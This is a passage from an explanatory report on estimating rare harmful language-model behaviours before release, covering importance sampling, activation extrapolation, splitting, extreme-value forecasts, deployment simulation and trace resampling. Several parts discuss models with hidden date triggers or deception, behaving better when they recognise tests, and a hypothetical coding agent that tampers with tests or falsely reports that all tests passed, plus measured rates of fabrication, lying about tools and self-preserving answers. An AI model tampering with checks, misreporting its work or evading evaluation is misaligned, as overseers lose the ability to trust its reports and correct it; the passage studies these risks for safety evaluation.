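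This misses combinations of tokens. If the target becomes likely only when the last two input tokens match, no single token raises the target's score much. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* therefore scores whole inputs. It starts from a random input and repeatedly proposes replacing one token, using gradients to pick promising replacements. The resulting walk spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

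Both methods have to find at least some inputs that produce the target token, or their estimate is zero. The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find any. The simpler one, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score on each random input, fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) is more ambitious:

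1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations of the last hidden layer. A single matrix multiplication turns these into the scores of all the tokens.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their components are uncorrelated.
3. In the rescaled space, find the shortest step from the average activation that makes the target token win. Call its direction d.
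4. Split each recorded activation into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b.
5. Pair every a with every b to make n² synthetic activations, and report the share in which the target token wins.

With 65,536 samples, this produces about 4.3 billion pairs. For each b, the winning values of a form a single interval, so the algorithm can sort the a values once and count how many fall inside each interval instead of checking every pair.

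Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both unusually high, and each is independently high on 1 input in 10,000. The true probability is then 1 in 100 million. Among 65,536 real inputs, about 6.5 have a high a and 6.5 have a high b, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and both values are high in about 43 of them, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100 million.

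The reduction in samples depends on how evenly the event is split between the two parts. In Wu and Hilton's idealised calculation, an even split reduces the number needed from about 1/p to about 1/√p, but there is no reduction if the event depends on a alone. The estimate can be wrong if a and b aren't independent. Step 2 removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a high a never occurs with a high b, the true probability in the example is zero, but QLD's estimate is still 1 in 100 million.

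### Which method won

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimates much more. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
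|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Naive sampling would nearly always return zero, so the best constant guess serves as the baseline instead. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and the bell-curve method barely beat the constant guess. The method that handles combinations of tokens did best on the larger models, probably because tokens interact more in those models. Even so, its score of 1.48 on the four-layer model is slightly worse than the score for overstating every probability tenfold.

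QLD improved with more samples, but its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD's independence assumption is the limiting factor.

They remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling, a form of red-teaming, fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their extreme case is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of about 1 in 2^256. Hilton's 2032 model may be closer to this case than to the rare tokens in the experiments.

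### Splitting in activation space

Part of the importance-sampling methods' advantage comes from the scoring. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's outputs with a fitted curve that raises zeros to a small positive number. Fitting that curve requires the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), ran the same test without the adjustment and added a method that applies splitting to activations instead of unfinished outputs. It starts with 2,000 activations from the last hidden layer and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and changes each copy at random, rejecting any change that lowers its score below the cut-off.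 Then it raises the cut-off and repeats until the target token is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed the cut-off in each round, so an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

The best method depended on how heavily the loss penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. When it penalized tenfold errors equally in either direction, splitting had the lowest average loss on the one-layer model, at 17, against 67 for QLD and more than 200 for either importance-sampling method. Splitting also had the lowest loss on the four-layer model and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did best on all three models because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling did worst in both comparisons because it so often returned zero.

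A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would normally rather overestimate a catastrophic risk than underestimate it, which favours QLD. But a method that overestimates every rare risk could lead the developer to spend months on failures that will never occur, and it would be poor at distinguishing a deceptive model from a harmless one.

The advantage of splitting under equal penalties is less certain than it looks from the averages. At one in a billion, the "true" probability is estimated from only about four events in 4.3 billion runs, so it is uncertain by nearly half. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest events, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD under the scoring that weights all tokens equally. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD.

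Splitting avoids QLD's recombination step, but it moves the copies according to a distribution fitted to ordinary activations and assumes that this fit holds in the tails. Rare events depend on those tails, where there are few data. With a bell-curve fit, 11 of 12 test estimates for hexadecimal inputs on the two-layer model were at least a thousand times too low. With the heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu normally use, one of the 12 was. The method may also visit activations that no text could produce, and so count failures that no input would cause.

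### RareTrap

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues introduced in September 2026, needs only prompts and responses, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model.

The method first turns random numbers into prompts. It draws 200 numbers from a bell curve and maps them to 40 points in the embedding space of a small open model, where each token is represented as a list of numbers. It then replaces each point with the nearest token to form a 40-token prompt. A small change to the 200 numbers usually gives a related prompt, so the method can search near prompts that produced bad responses.

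It then applies splitting to the prompts. In the first round it sends 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It generates new prompts from these, with responses at least as severe, until it has 1,000 again, and then repeats the process. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1.

Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of wasteful behaviour: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and near-total repetition. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of such a response was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses used their whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

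At these rates, RareTrap's advantage over direct counting is modest. It used 1,900 prompts on GPT-5.4, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about 25 overlong responses, enough for a rough estimate. On Claude, 3,700 random prompts would have produced only about one, so RareTrap helped more there. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct counting in four open-model cases and found that the estimates agreed closely, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

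The larger problem is the prompt distribution. Real users don't send strings of tokens chosen by a random map, and changing the map can greatly change the estimate. For Nemotron Nano 9B v2, an open model from NVIDIA, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 54.5% when the map used the model's own embeddings and 0.9% when it used those of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

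This kind of search also works unusually well for length and repetition, because a response can be somewhat too long before it is far too long. A hidden trigger may give no such warning. If the 2032 model behaves perfectly on every article that fails to convince it, the most severe responses in the first round are no closer to the failure than the rest, so they can't guide later rounds. For deception, a tester would need a score that rises before the deception appears, perhaps based on signs in the reasoning trace that the model is checking whether the situation is real.

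### Can this work for realistic models?

A basic mathematical objection to ARC's programme is that accurately estimating the probability of an arbitrary event in an arbitrary network is at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. ARC accepts this and says its estimates only need to be good enough to detect deliberate catastrophe.

ARC illustrates the idea with a logical formula made of 100 clauses, each of which is satisfied by 7 out of 8 random assignments of true and false. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million, that a random assignment satisfies them all. This estimate is correct on average for formulas written at random, but it may be badly wrong for a formula chosen because it is easy to satisfy. A trained network resembles the chosen formula, because training selected its weights for a purpose. ARC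 hopes that an estimator can start by treating the network as random and then take in the information that training used to shape it, with an amount of computation comparable to training. It does not yet have a method that does this for a trained language model.

The layer-by-layer calculation that ARC proposed in 2024 shows how difficult that is. It approximates the distribution of activations at one layer, uses that to approximate the next, and continues to the output. In ARC's counterexample, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but the approximation doesn't preserve how the first answer depends on the input, so it gives a 50% chance of a match. ARC considers the framework fundamentally flawed partly for this reason, and thinks a better method will have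 to consider all the layers together.

ARC's more recent work starts from much simpler networks. Hilton describes the goal as the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that analyzes the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. The method may need a hint about structure that is hard to find, such as the location of a hidden backdoor. ARC began with a one-layer network with random weights and estimated the chance that all of its output neurons would be active at once. Its method beat random sampling in theory and in tests. According to Parulekar and Liu, a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues including Hilton extends this work to wide networks with random weights, and its methods can also outperform sampling on some rare events.

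Random weights are the easy case because they contain no learned structure. Hilton says trained models will be much harder, and that ARC has not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers. The published comparisons on trained language models only cover models with up to four layers, and importance sampling beat QLD in the comparison ARC ran.

Deception by a frontier model is also a different kind of event from the output of a rare token. The experiments cover one pass through a small network, on a few dozen independently drawn tokens, and a developer could prevent the event they study by banning a word. A deceptive agent may need thousands of passes and run programs whose results also affect what it does. Wu and Hilton point out that a complex event can still be defined formally, such as by whether GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked if some code has a bug. But the estimator would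 then have to analyse the model that judges the output as well as the one that produces it. When an audience member raised the complexity of real threats, Hilton agreed that handling all of it sounded "kind of scarily ambitious".

For now, testers can randomise the details of a prompt without using any of the new estimators. A tester worried about a date trigger can run thousands of realistic tasks with different dates, names and news. This will find a trigger that some of the prompts match, but it provides almost no evidence about one that none of them match, so the tester should report both the result and how the prompts were varied.

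## From per-prompt probabilities to deployment risk

The expected number of harmful events after release is the number of queries multiplied by their average probability of causing harm. Suppose people send a chatbot 2.5 billion messages a day and one message in a million leads to a harmful event. The expected count is 2,500 events a day, with a standard deviation of about 50 if the events are independent. Angell and colleagues use a smaller example of a million queries a day, where the same rate gives an average of one event a day. About 37% of days would have no events.

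At this scale, even a large clean test can't rule out frequent events. By the rule of three, a million samples with no event are still consistent with a probability of up to 3 in a million, or 7,500 events a day at the assumed volume. Ruling out more than one event a day would take about 7.5 billion clean samples, or three days of the whole service's traffic.

Any error in the measured failure rate also carries over to the expected count. Broadwater forecasts incidents by multiplying volume by failure rate, so the choice of definition that raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate from 1.3% to 7.8% would make the forecast six times as large.

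### Spread and concentrated risk

Two models can have the same expected number of harmful events and need very different treatment. Suppose one model has a 1 in a million chance of causing harm on every query. The other is safe on nearly all queries, but 1 query in 10,000 carries a 1% chance of harm. Both average one event per million queries, or about 2,500 a day. The table shows the chance that a test of a million samples finds at least one event.

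| How the tester divides the samples | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 queries, once each | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 queries, 100 times each | 63% | 47% |
| 100 queries, 10,000 times each | 63% | 1% |

Repeating queries does no harm when the risk is spread evenly across queries, but it can easily miss risk concentrated in a few of them. Rerunning a query that failed shows which case applies, as with the two coding agents earlier.

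The remedies differ too. If the risk is concentrated, the developer can look for what the dangerous queries have in common, then retrain the model on them, block them or check them more carefully. A monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, run over all 2.5 billion messages, would catch 2,250 of the day's 2,500 events and raise 2.5 million false alarms. If the developer could pick out the 250,000 dangerous queries and monitor only those, it would catch the same 2,250 events with 250 false alarms. If the risk is evenly spread, there is no dangerous group to pick out, so the developer has to change the model's general behaviour or check everything.

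The concentration of risk also affects which users are harmed. A user whose job involves sending one of the dangerous queries 100 times a day will see a failure about once a day. If the risk is spread evenly across queries, a user who sends 100 a day would wait 27 years on average for a failure.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two small open models, 5 times each and then 150 times each in a separate run. The overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and stayed at 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B. But the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. Five samples per prompt were enough to forecast the number of incidents,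 but far too few to identify all the prompts that could cause them. Some of the extra prompts may be false alarms, since the judge's labels matched a human reviewer's on only 80% of 200 sampled responses.

They also tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later, using only the prompts' wording and the five-sample results. The 10% of prompts that their classifier ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well on Qwen. These rankings help a tester decide where to sample more, but a developer who monitored only the top 10% would miss at least three-quarters of the hidden failures.

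*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found concentration in medical use as well, with a small set of questions accounting for the worst errors and many models choosing the same dangerous answer to them. On several questions, the high-risk error rate averaged above 60% across six ways of supplying the models with evidence. Giving the models clean evidence cut the average high-risk error rate across all questions from 12.0% to 2.6%.

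Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is one way to report how concentrated the risk is. *SHARP* (2026) uses it to average a harm score over the worst 5% of prompts. Applied to the per-prompt probabilities of the two invented models, it gives 1 in a million for the model with evenly spread risk and 20 in a million for the model with concentrated risk. A 5% cut-off still hides most of the difference, because the dangerous queries make up only 0.01% of traffic and are 10,000 times as risky as the average query.

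### Severity, retries and long agent runs

A count treats all events alike, so a developer also needs to know how bad each one is. If each event wastes five minutes of a user's time, 2,500 events a day waste about 208 hours. Multiplying the count by the average severity works for small, reversible harms. For an irreversible harm, the useful number is the chance that it happens at all. At 2.5 billion messages a day, keeping that chance below 1% a year requires an average probability below about 1 in 90 trillion per message, which is too low for any test based on counting to confirm.

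Retries change the risk per task, whether they come from users, as earlier sections covered, or from software. Suppose a coding system reruns an agent until the tests pass. On a hard task, each attempt has a 1% chance of passing honestly and a 0.1% chance of passing because the agent tampered with the tests. About 9% of the accepted results would then involve tampering, because the system discards failed attempts. A developer who measures tampering per attempt would understate its rate among accepted results by a factor of about 90.

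The choice of unit also matters for long agent runs. If each step has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful action, a run of 300 steps has a 0.3% chance of containing one, and a million runs a day would produce about 3,000 harmful runs. But steps in the same run are rarely independent. If an agent that starts misbehaving usually takes 50 harmful actions in a row, 3,000 harmful actions would come from only about 60 runs. The rate per step is the same in both cases, so a forecast for agents should count whole runs.

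### Forecasting the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict the highest per-prompt probabilities among many queries from a much smaller test. They define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the largest per-prompt probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ.
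- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one event when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For 100,000 queries, the two invented models come out like this:

| Measure | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Behaviour frequency, with τ = 0.5% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 9.5% | 9.5% |

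All three depend on the upper tail of the distribution of probabilities across queries, and a small test contains few queries from that tail. Jones and colleagues fill the gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other maxima. They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and stretches out differences between small probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large number of random values approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel distribution. Its chance of exceeding ψ is

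S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. Far out in the tail, the inner exponential is very small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. So

ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β

which is a straight line in ψ. The same holds for the tail of the individual scores, with a different constant. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so it equals μ + β·ln n. Converting back to probabilities gives

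−ln p(n) = e^(−μ) · n^(−β)

The logarithm of the highest probability therefore follows a power law in the number of queries. The formula resembles the one for repeated jailbreak attempts, but it describes the worst query instead of the share of requests that have succeeded.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The query at the top 1% has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the one at the top 0.1% has a probability of 10⁻⁴. As n grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On the straight line, every further tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

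| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The same line implies that a model answering 100,000 queries once each would have roughly a 10% chance of producing the event at least once, although no single query would be likely to have a probability above a few per cent. The forecast is sensitive to the top measurements. If the tester had measured 3 in 100,000 at the top 0.1% instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. Jones and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by fitting the line to the ten highest scores, but ten is still very few points.

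### How well the forecasts did

The main tests covered requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues measured the probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, then used small subsets of the queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000.

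Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. The average error across all combinations was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,000 on average. The probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02.

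The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the straight line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the log-normal by more than 3. When a curve is fitted to ordinary queries, a small error in its tail can throw off the estimated number of queries beyond a high threshold by a factor of thousands.

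In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues approximated the probability of the harmful event by the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or one keyword within it. This takes a single pass through the model, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information. For a reasoning model, it would also ignore the traces that lead to the sentence. A deceptive plan has no fixed wording, so there is no single sentence to test for.

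A smaller check used real sampling, with 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 queries. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 orders of magnitude when the forecast was simply the highest probability already seen in the test. This check extrapolated over a shorter range, to 10,000 queries at most. It also counted any output containing a keyword as harmful, so some of those outputs may have been harmless.

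The same method predicted when a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, highlights an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the log-normal.

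Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that matching distributions aren't enough. If one prompt in 100 million triggers a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The highest scores in the test then come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them describes only ordinary prompts. The same problem would arise under the concentrated-risk model above, where a test of 1,000 queries has only a 10% chance of including a dangerous one.

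They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. The original tests instead produced overestimates, which Schwarzer and Niekum trace partly to how the method assigns a rarity to each of the top scores. The method can therefore err high or low depending on the model and the prompts, so a developer can't correct it with a fixed safety margin.

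They propose training the model until its highest scores fall on the line. A light version of this training cut squared error on held-out WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's other behaviour. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by moving the bad content later in its reply.

### Ordinary rewording

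Angell and colleagues found that small differences between queries matter, which makes forecasts across queries more important. They asked xAI's Grok-3 to reword 309 of the harmful StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version.

The estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The smallest of these figures are too small to confirm by counting harmful answers, but ordinary sampling supports the general finding. With 100 samples per request, the share of requests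 that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%.

Part of the effect comes from picking the worst of 25 rewordings, and some rewordings changed the meaning. One request was for help using a card dispute to "trick" a shop into a refund, while the reworded version left out "trick" and was about how to proceed legally. Even so, the hypothetical coding agent that hides failed tests in 1 of 1,000 runs could do so in 1 of 10 when a colleague phrases the same task differently.

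Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1 test query in 1,000 exceeds 10%, for example, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 500 new queries will. In a trial on the 7,725 reworded requests, with 30% as the test set and 70% standing in for deployment, the forecasts closely matched the results.

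The trial was easy because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request on both sides, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the test. The formula also can't forecast risk beyond the worst test query, because F(τ) is 1 above that point, which makes the forecast zero. Jones and colleagues can forecast further, but they have to trust the straight line. The two approaches would combine well, since better per-prompt estimates could replace the fixed sentence in the extreme-value method.

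### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests a new model on real conversations instead of invented queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and a judge labels it. The share of responses that the judge flags is the forecast for the share it will flag after release. The developer later checks this forecast by running the same judge on real traffic.

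The design takes one sample on each of many prompts, so it suits estimating an average rate. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, could read the reasoning traces for the categories that involve misalignment. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

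| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

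Fabricating facts here means presenting something as true when the trace indicates that it isn't. The judge flagged this in about 1 in 310 GPT-5.4 responses, so at least one form of deceptive reasoning is common enough to measure by simply counting cases.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5 times and tail errors roughly ten times larger. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues found the main cause, an imperfect copy of the production environment, by having GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, which should have reproduced its real rates but didn't. They estimate that with a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times.

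When a behaviour's rate changed by at least 1.5 times between releases, simulation correctly predicted the direction in 84% of cases. It was right in 92% of such cases in the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before and was right in 54%. But simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like the previous model, although it did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, simulation did better on 8, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours those will be.

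The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not all made before release. The researchers registered a first set in March 2026. After the model came out, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the results.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. An unexpected kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be discovered. Williams and colleagues had 700,000 conversations and, assuming that an audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times, could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000.

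The forecasts apply only to the kind of traffic they were based on, and the study left out business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the previous model lacked. Replaying them would not set off the date-triggered agent from earlier sections either, because they all took place before its trigger date.

### Whether the model can tell

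A measured rate is of little use if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of records in each group of traditional tests.

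The traces showed a similar pattern. In traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. On simulated traffic, all three of the study's measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the real figures. Two of the three depend on the model writing down its suspicion, so a model that noticed the test but didn't mention it in its trace would look unaware on those two.

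### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay because its run may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and databases. Rebuilding all those systems as they were is often impossible, and connecting an unreleased model to the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools instead. They gave this model the record of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services.

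The test used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. A judge saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real runs.

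That is encouraging for common misbehaviour. Rare paths are a harder test, because when an agent does something unusual, it departs from the recorded run and more of the imitation's replies have to be made up. For example, if an agent tries to switch off a log that no earlier agent touched, the record doesn't show what would have happened next.

### The public version

Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For 95% of the behaviours, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

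The public version's errors were about 37 times larger on the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools than on the rest, as expected given that WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Hiding the reasoning traces from the judge raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. An outsider without access to traces can therefore still measure many behaviours, but will do worst on those that depend on what information the model had.

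### Using a frequency in a release decision

A measured frequency is most useful when each event does limited, repairable damage. Suppose an agent completes 500,000 realistic test runs without deleting a file it should have kept. The rule of three puts the rate below about 6 in a million, so 10 million runs in the first year would cause at most about 60 deletions. If users have backups and restoring one costs $200, the developer is risking about $12,000 and can reasonably deploy the agent. If one deletion could destroy a hospital's only copy of its records, 60 possible deletions are a reason to take away the agent's permission to delete files.

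Frequencies also help a developer compare a new model with the old one, decide how many people should review alarms, and set the event rate at which it would withdraw the model. Simulation errors limit how precise these decisions can be. The errors are occasionally tenfold or more, so a forecast of 5 events per 100,000 is compatible with a real rate of 50 per 100,000, and the developer should check that it could cope with the higher rate.

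A high rate of harmful events in testing is a stronger reason to delay a release than a low rate is to approve one. If people confirm that the harmful events in a realistic test are genuine, the developer knows the problem exists, whatever the exact rate. A low rate supports a release only if the test queries resemble real ones, the judge recognises the harm, the model behaves no better in tests than in deployment, and no rare kind of query is missing. Attackers deliberately break the first condition by searching for queries that work. OpenAI therefore treats simulation as a supplement to red-teaming and to separate work on rare, severe risks.

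The acceptable probability of a catastrophic event is too low to confirm with any feasible number of clean samples. Extrapolation can give estimates that low, but only under assumptions that nobody can check at that range. A developer who wants to release a system that could cause a catastrophe therefore needs protection that works even if the model fails, such as limits on what the agent can access or a person's approval before any irreversible action.

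## Reading many traces to find where reasoning turns harmful

Developers who find a harmful sample usually want to know which part of the reasoning led to it. Reading the trace seldom shows this, because the sentence that states a harmful decision can come well after the one that made that decision likely. Developers can distinguish the two sentences by resampling from points inside the trace.

### Cutting a trace at each sentence

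The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the bad trace into sentences and cut it after the first one.
2. Have the model write many continuations from the cut, each running to a final answer or action.
3. Have the judge label the outcomes, and record what share of them is harmful.
4. Move the cut forward one sentence and repeat, then look for the sentences where the share jumps.

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent has told its user that every test passed when one had failed. The investigator draws 100 continuations at each cut and gets these invented results:

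| Cut after this sentence | False reports in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| "I'll run the test suite first." | 0 |
| "One test fails with a timeout." | 1 |
| "The user needs this finished today." | 4 |
| "That test is probably just unreliable." | 31 |
| "The rest of the work looks complete." | 38 |
| "I'll leave the failure out and say everything passed." | 96 |

The risk rose from 4% to 31% when the agent dismissed the failed test as unreliable, two sentences before the end of the trace. Anyone reading the trace would blame the last sentence, which states the plan, and a monitor looking for bad intentions would probably ignore the remark about the test. The rise from 31% to 38% means little, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

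The continuations drawn just before a sentence also show what the model might have written in its place. Suppose that 10 of the 100 drawn after "The user needs this finished today" call the test unreliable, and 3 of those 10 end in a false report. The other 90 take other steps, such as running the test again, and only 1 of them ends in a false report. The rate of false reports is then about 30% when the agent dismisses the test and about 1% when it doesn't. A developer could then, for instance, make the agent rerun any failed test before it continues.

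In any trace chosen because it ended badly, the risk of a bad ending must rise from the per-prompt probability at the start to 100% at the end. The risk before a sentence equals the average risk after it, taken over everything the model might write next, so small falls in other traces balance a jump in this one. A steep rise in one trace shows where that run went wrong, but it takes several bad traces to show whether runs tend to go wrong at the same kind of sentence.

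Sampling 100 continuations after every sentence of a 200-sentence trace takes 20,000 runs. An investigator can first cut the trace at every twentieth sentence, which takes 1,000 runs, and then add cuts where the rate of harmful outcomes changes sharply between cuts. If the trace comes from an agent, someone also has to restore or simulate the files and tools as they were at each cut.

### The blackmail experiments

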